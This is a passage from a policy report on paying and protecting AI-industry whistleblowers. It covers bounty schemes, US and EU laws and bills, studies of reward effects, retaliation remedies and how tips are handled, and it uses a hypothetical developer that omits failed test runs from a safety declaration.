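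Beri and Baker caution that people who already have a strong incentive to find violations, such as auditors, may not need the full reward. They also warn that suddenly introducing a very generous programme could give companies an argument for resisting audits, so it may be better to extend it gradually to more laws. They knew of only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical than their own.

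### Bounties that anyone can collect

A more radical idea is to pay anyone who catches an offender, insider or not. The economist Robin Hanson set it out in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* and later called it the fine-insured bounty system. Courts would punish nearly every crime with a fine, and private bounty hunters would gather the evidence and bring the cases. Everyone would have to carry insurance that would cover even a very large fine.

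Under Hanson's rule in *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, the fine equals the social harm of the offence divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus the cost of enforcement. If a false declaration did $100 million of harm and had a 20% chance of being caught, the fine would be $500 million plus that cost. The formula resembles the one for deterring Northmoor, but uses the harm to others instead of the company's gain. For a lie about a catastrophic risk, the harm could be much larger than the gain and much harder to estimate.

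*Fine-insured bounties as AI deterrent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied the idea to AI. Its author, who called it a "hare-brained scheme", imagined Arkansas fining anyone $1,000 for trying to advance AI and giving the money directly to whoever reported them, though the author thought the fine should be much higher. The scheme was meant to stop AI development rather than make developers' statements more truthful.

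Paying the whole fine to the informant makes collusion possible. *Fine-insured bounties as AI deterrent* acknowledges that offenders who turned themselves in would only be paying themselves. Excluding them from the bounty would not help much, because a friend could report them and return the money. Hanson's version allows the bounty and the fine to differ, so the bounty could be smaller than the fine.

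The insurance is more useful for AI oversight than a bounty open to everyone. With it, a small developer could pay a fine larger than its assets, and an insurer facing a possible $600 million bill would want to see Northmoor's test logs before selling it a policy. Outside bounty hunters might catch a false claim about a public model by testing it themselves, but they have no lawful way to find 200 missing runs in a company's internal records. In practice, only insiders could collect a bounty for exposing that kind of lie.

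### Which AI laws and bills offer money

The main AI laws and bills that deal with whistleblowers protect them but don't pay them. SB 53 forbids policies that stop covered employees from reporting and requires companies to set up an anonymous internal channel, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. Michigan's proposed AI Safety and Security Transparency Act would also protect whistleblowers, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would ban retaliation against insiders who report certain kinds of misconduct, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

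| Law or bill | Status | What it offers insiders |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Protection, no reward |
| EU AI Act | In force | Anonymous reporting to the AI Office, no reward |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced in Congress in May 2025 | Protection, no reward |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Passed by the Senate in May 2026; pending in the House in June | 10% to 30% of collected fines, and protection |

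The exception in the table concerns computer chips, not declarations about AI models. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who report illegal exports of advanced American chips, many of them to China. As Lawfare explains, it follows the SEC's approach rather than *qui tam*. Under that approach, the agency, here the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, investigates and collects the fine. FDD Action (2026) reports that the House version would pay rewards when enforcement actions exceed $1 million.

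The bill addresses several weaknesses of other programmes. Fines for export violations would go into a fund that pays the rewards, so the programme would need no new public money. If the bureau finds a report credible, it would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days and update the whistleblower every 30 days, according to Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. Federal employees could not collect rewards for information they learned through their official duties. The deadlines could make a good tip more likely to succeed, but only if the bureau has enough investigators to meet them.

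A House committee approved its version by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Senate passed the bill unanimously the following month, as Senator Mark Warner (2026), a co-sponsor, announced. Whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) described it as pending in the House on 11 June. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

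The rewards could be large because export fines grow with the size of the deal. The bureau can impose a civil fine of up to twice a transaction's value, and Lawfare notes that several reported smuggling cases from 2024 involved shipments worth more than $100 million each. A $100 million shipment could therefore lead to a $200 million fine. The minimum 10% share of that fine would be $20 million, which is what Northmoor's researcher would need to break even at a 10% chance of success.

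## What studies show about paying whistleblowers

Many whistleblowers came forward when nobody was offering a reward, so money is clearly not their only motive. Offering a reward might even put off people who would have reported out of conscience. The calculation for Northmoor's researcher doesn't account for this, because it assumes that a person will take the risk of speaking up if the reward is large enough.

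Researchers have studied past cases, compared companies and courts where the rewards differed, and run experiments. Past cases show what whistleblowers went through, but leave out everyone who stayed silent. Experiments can include people who choose not to report, but usually only a few dollars are at stake.

### Thirty famous whistleblowers

Beri and Baker chose their 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and news reports to work out, among other things, why the person had come forward. Beri and Baker give a range instead of a single percentage where the sources left too many cases unclear.

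At least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, but most may have had other motives too. At least a third had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Money could have been the only motive for just one of them, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. But this is weak evidence against rewards, because only four of the whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them.

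Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and 20% to 30% lost their jobs unfairly. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of about half, although it helped 17% to 30%. Before reporting, at least 43% had feared retaliation and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their reports, a doubt that also makes a reward less attractive.

The sample has a serious bias, which Beri and Baker acknowledge. Lists of notable whistleblowers leave out people whose tips went nowhere and people who never reported. If colleagues who stayed silent had moral objections as often as the whistleblowers did, conscience would not explain who speaks up. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by noting what they could find about those colleagues. The selection of notable cases probably also explains why only 13% of the sample sought anonymity, because anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous.

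Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) studied 26 people who stood to gain a reward because they had sued pharmaceutical companies under the False Claims Act. Beri and Baker report that the group's three main motives were integrity, justice and altruism, and that half the group had stress-related health problems such as panic attacks or insomnia. People who expect a large payment may prefer to describe themselves as principled, but the study at least suggests that the prospect of money need not drive out other motives.

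### Fraud cases with and without a reward

A better test is whether insiders expose more wrongdoing where they can be paid for reporting it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined the reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the 216 cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%, according to a summary in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021). The employees' share was 41% in industries where they could be paid under the False Claims Act and 14% elsewhere, according to *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020).

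That is a large difference, but money may not explain all of it. Industries that bill the government, such as healthcare and defence, differ from others in many ways. The figures are also shares of detected frauds, so if auditors were worse at catching fraud in hospitals than in banks, the employees' share would be higher in hospitals even if no more employees came forward.

Dey and colleagues came closer to an experiment. They studied 5,138 False Claims Act lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. During that period, three federal appeals courts made decisions that increased what whistleblowers could expect to earn. One court, for example, ruled in 2002 that damages could exceed the amount the whistleblower had first alleged. Each decision applied only in that court's region, so the researchers could compare changes there with changes elsewhere.

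After these decisions, the affected courts received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, which Dey and colleagues take as a sign that the extra tips were worth pursuing. The share of cases the department joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3%. If the money had mainly attracted baseless claims, both shares should have fallen.

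One of the three decisions complicates this result. In 1994 an appeals court limited the department's power over settlements in cases it had not joined. The ruling could have made settling easier and given the department a reason to join more cases, even if the tips had not improved. The study also measures the effect of increasing an existing reward, which may differ from the effect of introducing one.

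Dey and colleagues found no fall in the proportion of whistleblowers who had raised the problem inside the company before suing. This is some reassurance that large rewards don't discourage early warnings. But the researchers could not see internal complaints that never led to a lawsuit, including those that persuaded the company to stop.

The study also tracked as many as 1,168 whistleblowers to see how reporting had affected them. In their court papers, more than a third of the employees said the company had fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation. Compared with colleagues of the same sex, similar age and similar position, whistleblowers had incomes $5,500 to $6,500 a year lower, even ten years after suing. The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, which would cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 21 years.

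These figures make whistleblowing look much less ruinous than the famous cases do, but the real losses may be larger. Dey and colleagues estimated each person's income from the median income of their neighbourhood, so a whistleblower who took a pay cut but didn't move might show no loss. Fewer than 30% of the lawsuits ended in a settlement, so most whistleblowers probably received nothing.

### Whether rewards prevent fraud

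Legislatures reward whistleblowers mainly to discourage companies from misconduct. The largest estimate of that effect comes from *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023), which examines Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for disabled people and those over 65. Leder-Luis chose four types of alleged fraud that had led to some of the largest successful whistleblower cases, involving dozens of lawsuits and hundreds of defendants.

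Leder-Luis estimated the savings from whistleblower lawsuits by comparing spending on the treatments they affected with a mix of spending on similar treatments they did not affect. He chose a mix that had followed the same path before the lawsuits, and counted the gap that appeared afterwards as the saving. It came to $18.9 billion over five years, after subtracting any increase in spending on substitute treatments. The settlements themselves brought in $1.9 billion. Handling whistleblower cases of all kinds cost the federal government less than $108.5 million in 2018.

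The estimated savings are large enough that even a sizable error would not erase them, but they come from some of the most successful lawsuits, and a typical one would probably save less. Leder-Luis also did not compare the results with what would have happened without rewards, when government investigators might have caught some of these frauds themselves. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out any other kinds of fraud that the lawsuits discouraged.

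The SEC's programme, which Congress created in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, is harder to evaluate because it began for all listed US companies at almost the same time. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies that already risked being reported by paid whistleblowers with companies that did not. The first group faced this risk because a state pension fund owned their shares and the state paid whistleblowers who exposed accounting fraud. The SEC's programme should therefore have made more difference to the second group. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*, that group's scores on a standard measure of fraud risk fell by up to 22%.

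A lower score means that a company's accounts look less like those of a company committing fraud, but it doesn't establish that there was less fraud. Raleigh (2024), in *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading*, looked at behaviour more directly. After the programme began, corporate insiders' profits from buying shares fell at the companies it affected most, relative to those of insiders at other companies. Both studies suggest deterrence, but the Dodd–Frank Act also banned retaliation, so the rewards may not be the only cause.

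Business groups doubt that the money is well spent. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) uses research on whistleblowers' motives to argue that the law systematically overpays them and their lawyers. Some whistleblowers would no doubt have come forward for less, but officials cannot tell in advance which ones, and the extra lawsuits that Dey and colleagues found suggest that other people respond to money. In 2018 the government kept most of the $2.1 billion that whistleblowers' lawsuits recovered, while whistleblowers received $301 million.

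### Rewards in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can see who stays silent as well as who reports. Butler and colleagues ran an experiment with 471 participants at a Californian university. They grouped some participants into "firms" of a manager and two employees. The manager could double the firm's shared fund by breaking the rules, which benefited the employees but took money from six other participants who played the public.

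Each employee decided in advance whether to report the manager if this happened. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In some sessions a whistleblower received a $5 reward, for a net gain of $2.50. Butler and colleagues varied whether members of the public knew that the manager's conduct had cost them money, and whether they could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face.

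| What the public knew and could do | Employees who would report without a reward | With a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know of the loss; could not respond | 19% | 59% |
| Did not know of the loss; could send a face | 9% | 40% |
| Knew of the loss; could not respond | 23% | 21% |
| Knew of the loss; could send a face | 18% | 57% |

The reward greatly increased reporting in three of the four situations. It made no difference when the public knew of the loss but could not respond, though that result comes from a small sample, in which five of 22 employees reported without a reward and five of 24 with one. Butler and colleagues speculate that employees in that situation already had a stronger moral reason to report, which the payment undermined, but they had not designed the experiment to test this idea. The experiment also could not show whether rewards deter misconduct, because only about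 8% of the 103 managers broke the rules.

Payments can encourage false reports if people receive them whether or not their report is true. Wallmeier (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, tested anonymity and a guarantee that an employee who reported would not lose money. With both in place, the share of employees willing to report real embezzlement rose from 72% to 89%, and managers embezzled in 8% of rounds instead of 41%. But the share willing to make a false report rose from 13% to 54%, because any report secured the employee's money. Managers also became less willing to cooperate with employees. A reward paid only for a proven violation encourages false reports much less.

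More reports do not always mean less wrongdoing. In another laboratory experiment, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (*Whistleblower Protection*, 2020) found that protection increased reporting, but detection and deterrence did not improve as their theory had predicted, partly because reports became less informative once protection was available.

People may also delay reporting until they qualify for a reward. Scheetz and Wall asked office workers and managers how they would respond to frauds above and below the threshold for an SEC reward. Knowing about the rewards appeared to make them more inclined to delay. In later interviews, some people were unsure whether the threshold applied to the size of the fraud or the size of the penalty, even with the rule in front of them. An employee who thinks the fraud itself has to exceed $1 million has a reason to let it grow. An AI law could avoid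 this confusion by stating the threshold more clearly, though the study only shows what people intended to do.

### When money puts people off

Psychologists call it crowding out when a payment weakens a person's moral reasons for doing something. The strongest evidence that this can happen to whistleblowers comes from a field experiment that Fiorin ran with Afghanistan's education ministry (*Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, 2022). In a confidential phone survey, 2,040 employees at 151 schools could report colleagues who had been absent from work.

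Fiorin offered some of the employees money for each absent colleague they reported. Separately, some were told that the ministry might see their answers and punish the absentees, while others got a guarantee that it would not.

| What could happen to the colleague | Employees who reported someone without a reward | With a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Possible punishment | 15% | 10% |
| No punishment | 6% | 12% |

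The reward cut reporting by about a third when reports could harm a colleague, but almost doubled it when they could not. The sum was therefore large enough to tempt people, but many apparently did not want to profit from a colleague's punishment. In a later survey, 42% of respondents thought unpaid reporting was wrong, and 69% thought paid reporting was wrong. The reward reduced reporting only in schools where most staff opposed paid reporting.

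Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether rewards crowd out non-financial motives for reporting. An experiment in *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* found that financial incentives can discourage reporting in some contexts. But Butler and colleagues found no sign that a reward weakened the effect of public approval. When the public knew of the loss and employees could also earn a reward, the prospect of receiving a smiling or frowning face from the public raised reporting from 21% to 57%.

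Crowding out would probably be weaker in a programme like the SEC's. Fiorin's rewards were worth a few hours' pay, and a much larger sum might have outweighed people's reluctance. The Afghan teachers were also reporting named colleagues in close communities, whereas a tip about a false declaration is mainly about a company. Fiorin lists payment size and ties between colleagues among the possible reasons the results differ from those of earlier studies.

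Even where crowding out occurs, a reward can increase the total number of reports. Suppose that 15 of 100 insiders would report without payment and that a reward drives away a third of them, as it did in Afghanistan. The number of reports stays the same if the reward persuades five of the other 85, about 6%, to report, and rises if it persuades more. Beri and Baker accept that the experiments conflict but conclude that rewards seem to do more good than harm. That looks right for large rewards, but the case for small ones is weaker. A law could let whistleblowers give the reward to charity, so that nobody has to profit from a colleague's punishment.

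### What carries over to AI companies

None of these studies tested rewards on employees of AI developers, who have much more to lose than most of the people studied. Rank-and-file employees filed about 59% of the employee lawsuits that Dey and colleagues examined, and the expected reward of $140,000 equaled roughly three years of their salary. The same amount would cover 7% of the $2 million that Northmoor's researcher has at stake. We therefore can't use the finding that better rewards produced 6.9% more lawsuits to predict how many AI researchers would respond, especially to the $300,000 that a 30% share would pay under SB 53.

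Highly paid employees can still report for moral reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million at OpenAI with no reward on offer. But a system that depends on such courage will miss colleagues who have the same evidence and can't afford to risk their income.

The Afghan result may be relevant to AI despite the different setting, because the AI industry is close-knit. Social pressure discouraged at least 47% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample. A tip about Northmoor could end the career of the manager who had the test reworded, and the researcher may know that manager's friends at every other company they might want to join. Fiorin found that rewards backfired only where most colleagues disapproved of them, so it would be worth surveying AI employees about rewards before settling on a programme.

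Secrecy might make rewards more useful. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, when the public did not know that it had lost anything, few employees reported without a reward, particularly if they expected the public to judge them. The reward raised reporting in that situation by 31 to 40 percentage points. The public would be similarly unaware if Northmoor sent a misleading summary to a confidential file.

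Regulators would also struggle to measure whether rewards made developers more honest. Leder-Luis could estimate savings because Medicare keeps records of the treatments it pays for. California has no comparable record of how many test results developers leave out, so a fall in tips could mean that companies had stopped lying or that employees had stopped reporting. If declarations gave the number of runs and failures, regulators could at least compare those figures over time.

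The SEC's whistleblower programme had paid out more than $2.2 billion by the end of 2024. An analysis of more than 5,000 SEC enforcement records in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, suggests that the programme concentrated enforcement on the violations that are easiest to detect. An AI office could likewise see many cases about late incident reports and very few about tests that were too easy.

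The studies are least informative about dangers that break no law. Most of the evidence on rewards concerns fraud, where a court can establish a violation and impose a penalty that funds the whistleblower's reward. If Northmoor had neither run its logging test nor promised to, the researcher might still believe that the model was dangerous. Reporting it could harm the researcher just as much, but there would be no fine from which to pay a reward.

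## Protecting insiders and making good their losses

A ban on retaliation, unlike a reward, could help a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous but can't name a law that Northmoor has violated. However, most existing bans protect only people who report lawbreaking, and few deal clearly with company shares.

### What an AI employee can lose

Median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in shares, according to self-reported figures in Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*. Employees usually come to own their shares in stages, a process called vesting, and may be able to sell them only at certain times. After a few years, an employee who is thinking of reporting the company can have several times their annual salary tied up in it.

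Whistleblowers also risk not finding another job. Google fired Margaret Mitchell, co-lead of its Ethical AI team, after she protested against a colleague's dismissal. She later described being "terrified that I was never going to get a job in tech again", as quoted in San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Some well-known AI whistleblowers have continued their careers, but people who exposed Meta's conduct went without work for years. Employees on work visas could lose the right to stay in the United States along with their job.

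A company can also sue over confidentiality. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that, since 2016, federal law has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer. The protection applies only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Northmoor's researcher could therefore give the Attorney General the logs of all 400 test runs. This protection would not cover giving them to a newspaper, or using them to report a danger that broke no law.

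### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. Those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. William Saunders, who resigned from an OpenAI safety team that February, told a Senate hearing that the agreement also forbade people to reveal that they had signed it. Each person who left therefore had to decide whether to sign without knowing what others had done.

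Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. Press coverage, rather than the law, forced OpenAI to apologise, promise not to enforce the terms and say it would remove them from future contracts. Bullock and Arnold pointed out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that OpenAI's promise left other developers free to write similar contracts.

A few weeks later, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, but many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies for a way to raise concerns anonymously with their boards, regulators and independent experts, and for a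 promise not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

### Who the law covers

SB 53 protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the Labor Code text published by FindLaw. Northmoor's researcher qualifies because she ran the logging test. An engineer from another team who saw the first 200 results probably doesn't, nor does a contractor who helped run the test. The Illinois General Assembly used the same definition in drafting SB 315.

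Early versions of the California bill covered all employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. Lawmakers shortened the list in early September 2025, and several of the bill's supporters objected. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, warned that the change threatened accountability in a barely regulated industry. Contractors often outnumber employees at AI companies, and the San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect them.

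Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended narrow coverage. Gandhi argued that if too many people had protection, more would use it unfairly against companies, which also wanted to protect their trade secrets and avoid disputes.

The argument about trade secrets better supports limiting where people can take their reports. SB 53 already does this by protecting reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to the press. A contractor who wrote to the Attorney General in confidence would reveal nothing to a competitor. Gandhi's concern about unfair use is more persuasive, since wider protection would probably bring more mistaken reports for officials to sort through.

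An older California law makes the gap smaller than the critics suggest. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in any job who report a violation of any law to the government or inside their company. SB 53 made Northmoor's false statement unlawful, so the engineer could report it under the older law. SB 53's narrow definition most hurts contractors, and employees outside the safety team who want to report a danger that breaks no law.

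Outside evaluators are harder to cover under these laws. A researcher at a group such as METR might discover that a developer had reported only its favourable results, but the researcher works for METR, which often partners with developers without being paid by them. The developer could retaliate by ending METR's access, and a right to get one's job back would not restore it. Gitau and colleagues want federal law to cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

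They cite the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a US law against corporate fraud, as a warning. By 2010, the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary instead of the listed company. Congress then extended the law to subsidiaries.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers far more people, including contractors and their staff, shareholders, volunteers and job applicants. So an evaluator working for a developer's contractor would have a much better claim in Europe.

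### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests show that a new model could carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get round, and releases the model anyway. The company might not have broken any law, so an employee who told the government might have no protection.

SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects covered employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Under the act, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk", so an employee can report it before anything has gone wrong. The San Francisco Public Press reads the act as protecting most reports only after someone has come to harm, because three of the four types of critical safety incident require harm. But the list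 of incident types helps to define which employees the act covers, not what they may report.

The act's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, is still very high. The risk must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as helping to create a biological weapon or escaping human control. An employee needs only a reasonable belief, so Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, overstated the test when she complained that an employee would need "a crystal ball". But a model that gave terrorists expert help with ordinary explosives might fall outside the list, however many people those explosives could kill.

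Under a simpler existing standard, US government employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. Illinois's general whistleblower law gives all employees similar protection, but the AI clause in SB 315 covers public safety risks only if they arise from catastrophic AI risk, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, but the state's general law uses the simpler standard. An AI employee may therefore be better protected in New York than in California, even though California has a special clause for AI whistleblowers.

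The EU Directive protects people only when they report breaches, including breaches of the AI Act. This can still cover reports about serious risks, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks, and ignoring one may itself be a breach.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill that has not become law, would protect people who report violations of federal law or security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI. It would also protect people who report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues object to that phrase because a whistleblower might have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. Northmoor could argue that its reworded test was an appropriate response.

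The bill has a larger gap for anyone exposing a false declaration, because it mentions only federal violations and Northmoor's sentence violates California law. The researcher could use the federal protection only by presenting the omission as a danger to the public, or by finding a federal law that the omission also broke. Gitau and colleagues propose adding state laws on AI to those the bill covers.

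### Where a report can go

| Law or bill | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees in safety roles | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of the act | Attorney General, federal authorities, some managers and colleagues |
| Illinois SB 315 | Employees in safety roles | Much as in California | Includes an internal channel and the Attorney General's hotline |
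| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and many others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company or authorities; the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal violations, security weaknesses, badly handled dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |

California and Illinois both require large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, update the whistleblower every month and brief officers and directors every quarter. The EU's AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025, but the Directive's protections only began to cover reports of AI Act breaches in August 2026. The Directive requires whoever receives a report to acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*,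 recommend such deadlines because people who expect nothing to happen tend not to report. A researcher in San Francisco could use the European tool, but if fired for doing so, would probably struggle to get the job back through a European court.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects someone who goes to the press. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if official channels had failed or the danger was imminent. Ganz and Koch, who also worked on that proposal, advise against such a clause in their guide of the same month because it would be unprecedented in the United States. Limiting protection to official channels keeps dangerous details away from criminals and competitors, but leaves an employee with no protected way to raise the concern if officials ignore the report.

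### Contracts that buy silence

A right to report does little to protect employees if they can sign it away when they are hired. An early draft of SB 53 prohibited any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevented reporting, and the Institute for Law & AI warned that the ban might not cover individual confidentiality agreements. The enacted version also mentions contracts. Under the federal bill, employees could not waive the rights it grants through any contract, including an agreement to settle disputes in private arbitration.

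An unenforceable contract can still frighten someone who doesn't know it is unenforceable. Gitau and colleagues therefore want a ban like the SEC's on using agreements that discourage reports, instead of only cancelling the agreements afterwards.

Even that might not have helped Kokotajlo. OpenAI could have added an exception for reports to the government and still demanded a promise never to criticise it in public. None of these rules would clearly forbid such an agreement, because it would leave the right to report intact. Preventing a repeat would require a separate rule that a company can't take back vested shares because a former employee refuses to stay silent.

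### Proving retaliation

Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of the executive objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was for sexual discrimination against a male employee and was unrelated to the objections. The executive denies the allegation. Neither outsiders nor courts can tell from the timing alone who is right.

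SB 53 and the federal bill divide the burden of proof. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Gitau and colleagues would add a rule from California's general employment law, under which a court presumes retaliation if the employer acts against the employee within 90 days of the report. The company could still rebut the presumption, or avoid it by keeping the whistleblower on until the 90 days had passed.

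### The federal bill in December 2026

Five senators from both parties joined Chuck Grassley in introducing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the House. Twenty-two groups wrote in support to the responsible Senate committee, according to the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But the Senate bill never moved beyond its referral to that committee, the only action listed in Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

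In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text on 8 December but didn't mention the amendment in its announcement. Like the chips bill, the separate whistleblower bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

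### How much of the loss each remedy replaces

Suppose an employee earns $560,000 a year, half in cash and half in new shares, and holds another $2 million in vested shares. The company fires them for reporting and cancels the vested shares. After two years without work, the employee wins in court and gets the job back. By then they have lost $560,000 in cash pay, $560,000 in new shares and the original $2 million. A $300,000 legal bill brings the total loss to $3.42 million.

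Kokotajlo had resigned, so back pay would not have helped. An employee in that position with the same legal bill would lose $2.3 million.

| What the employee receives | Shortfall if fired | Shortfall if they had resigned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3.42 million | $2.3 million |
| Legal costs | $3.12 million | $2 million |
| Legal costs and cash back pay | $2.56 million | $2 million |
| Legal costs and double cash back pay | $2 million | $2 million |
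| The same, with new shares included in double back pay | $880,000 | $2 million |
| The same, with the vested shares returned as well | None; $1.12 million ahead | None |
| Legal costs and half the vested shares | $2.12 million | $1 million |

The federal bill offers reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages and legal costs, but does not mention shares. Gitau and colleagues think courts would probably let a whistleblower recover vested shares and might count unvested ones in back pay, but few cases have settled this. A California appeal court held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages. Depending on how a judge read the bill, the fired employee could end up $2 million short or $1.12 million ahead. Gitau and colleagues propose naming shares in the back-pay clause, and Congress could name vested shares too.

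The law should also set the date for valuing the shares. If the $2 million in shares doubled in value during the lawsuit, a payment based on the old price would leave the employee $2 million short. Returning the shares themselves would avoid the problem.

All these figures assume that the employee wins. Under the most generous version in the table, a fired employee would receive $4.54 million in total against a loss of $3.42 million, so they would need about a 75% chance of winning to break even on average. The calculation also assumes that they can return to work for the people they reported. If they instead took a job elsewhere that paid $300,000 a year, they would earn $260,000 a year less than before. Over five years they would lose $1.3 million, which is more than the $1.12 million they would have gained by winning.

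Keeping the employee in the job from the start would be better. Ganz and Koch recommend letting a court order this as soon as it finds reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated. If the order came after three months, the employee would lose $140,000 in pay and new shares instead of $1.12 million. For employees on visas, Gitau and colleagues propose permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending.

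A legal defence fund would pay less but could help earlier, and its help wouldn't have to depend on winning a case. The nonprofit AIWI offers defence grants to AI whistleblowers and puts them in touch with lawyers, some of whom work for free. It also runs a service that lets insiders consult independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information. Northmoor's researcher could use it to ask whether rewording a test after a bad result is normal practice.

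Replacing forfeited shares would take far more money. Gitau and colleagues raise the idea of accelerated vesting, which would immediately give a whistleblower the shares they would otherwise have earned over several years. For the employee in this example, three years of unvested shares would be worth $840,000. But someone like Kokotajlo, whose shares had already vested, would still need to be compensated for the original $2 million.

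A public fund could instead advance the employee half the value of forfeited vested shares once an official found reasonable cause to believe the company had retaliated. The fund would then recover the money from the company. The employee would receive $1 million without a two-year wait. Fines for retaliation could finance the fund. Gitau and colleagues propose a maximum fine of 1% of worldwide revenue per violation. For Northmoor, that would be $200 million, enough for 200 such payments.

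## Checking declarations and sorting true tips from false ones

Rewards and protection bring in tips, but an office that can't tell true tips from false ones may fine honest companies and let liars go. Suppose Northmoor's researcher tells California's Attorney General that the company left 200 test runs out of its summary. The official who opens the message knows only that someone who may work at Northmoor disputes the company's summary.

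There is little research on what that official should do next. Beri and Baker say that a whistleblower programme has to attract tips and process them, but they studied only how to attract them. They still recommend enough staff and money to sift tips, because an office that handles tips badly will receive fewer good ones.

### From the inbox to a decision

At intake, the office records when the tip arrived and gives the researcher a way to answer questions without revealing their name. The date can decide whether Northmoor still qualifies for a self-reporting discount. The office also needs to record who read the tip and what they did with it. The SEC refuses a reward if its enforcement staff never used the information, and without such records nobody could fairly settle whether they had.

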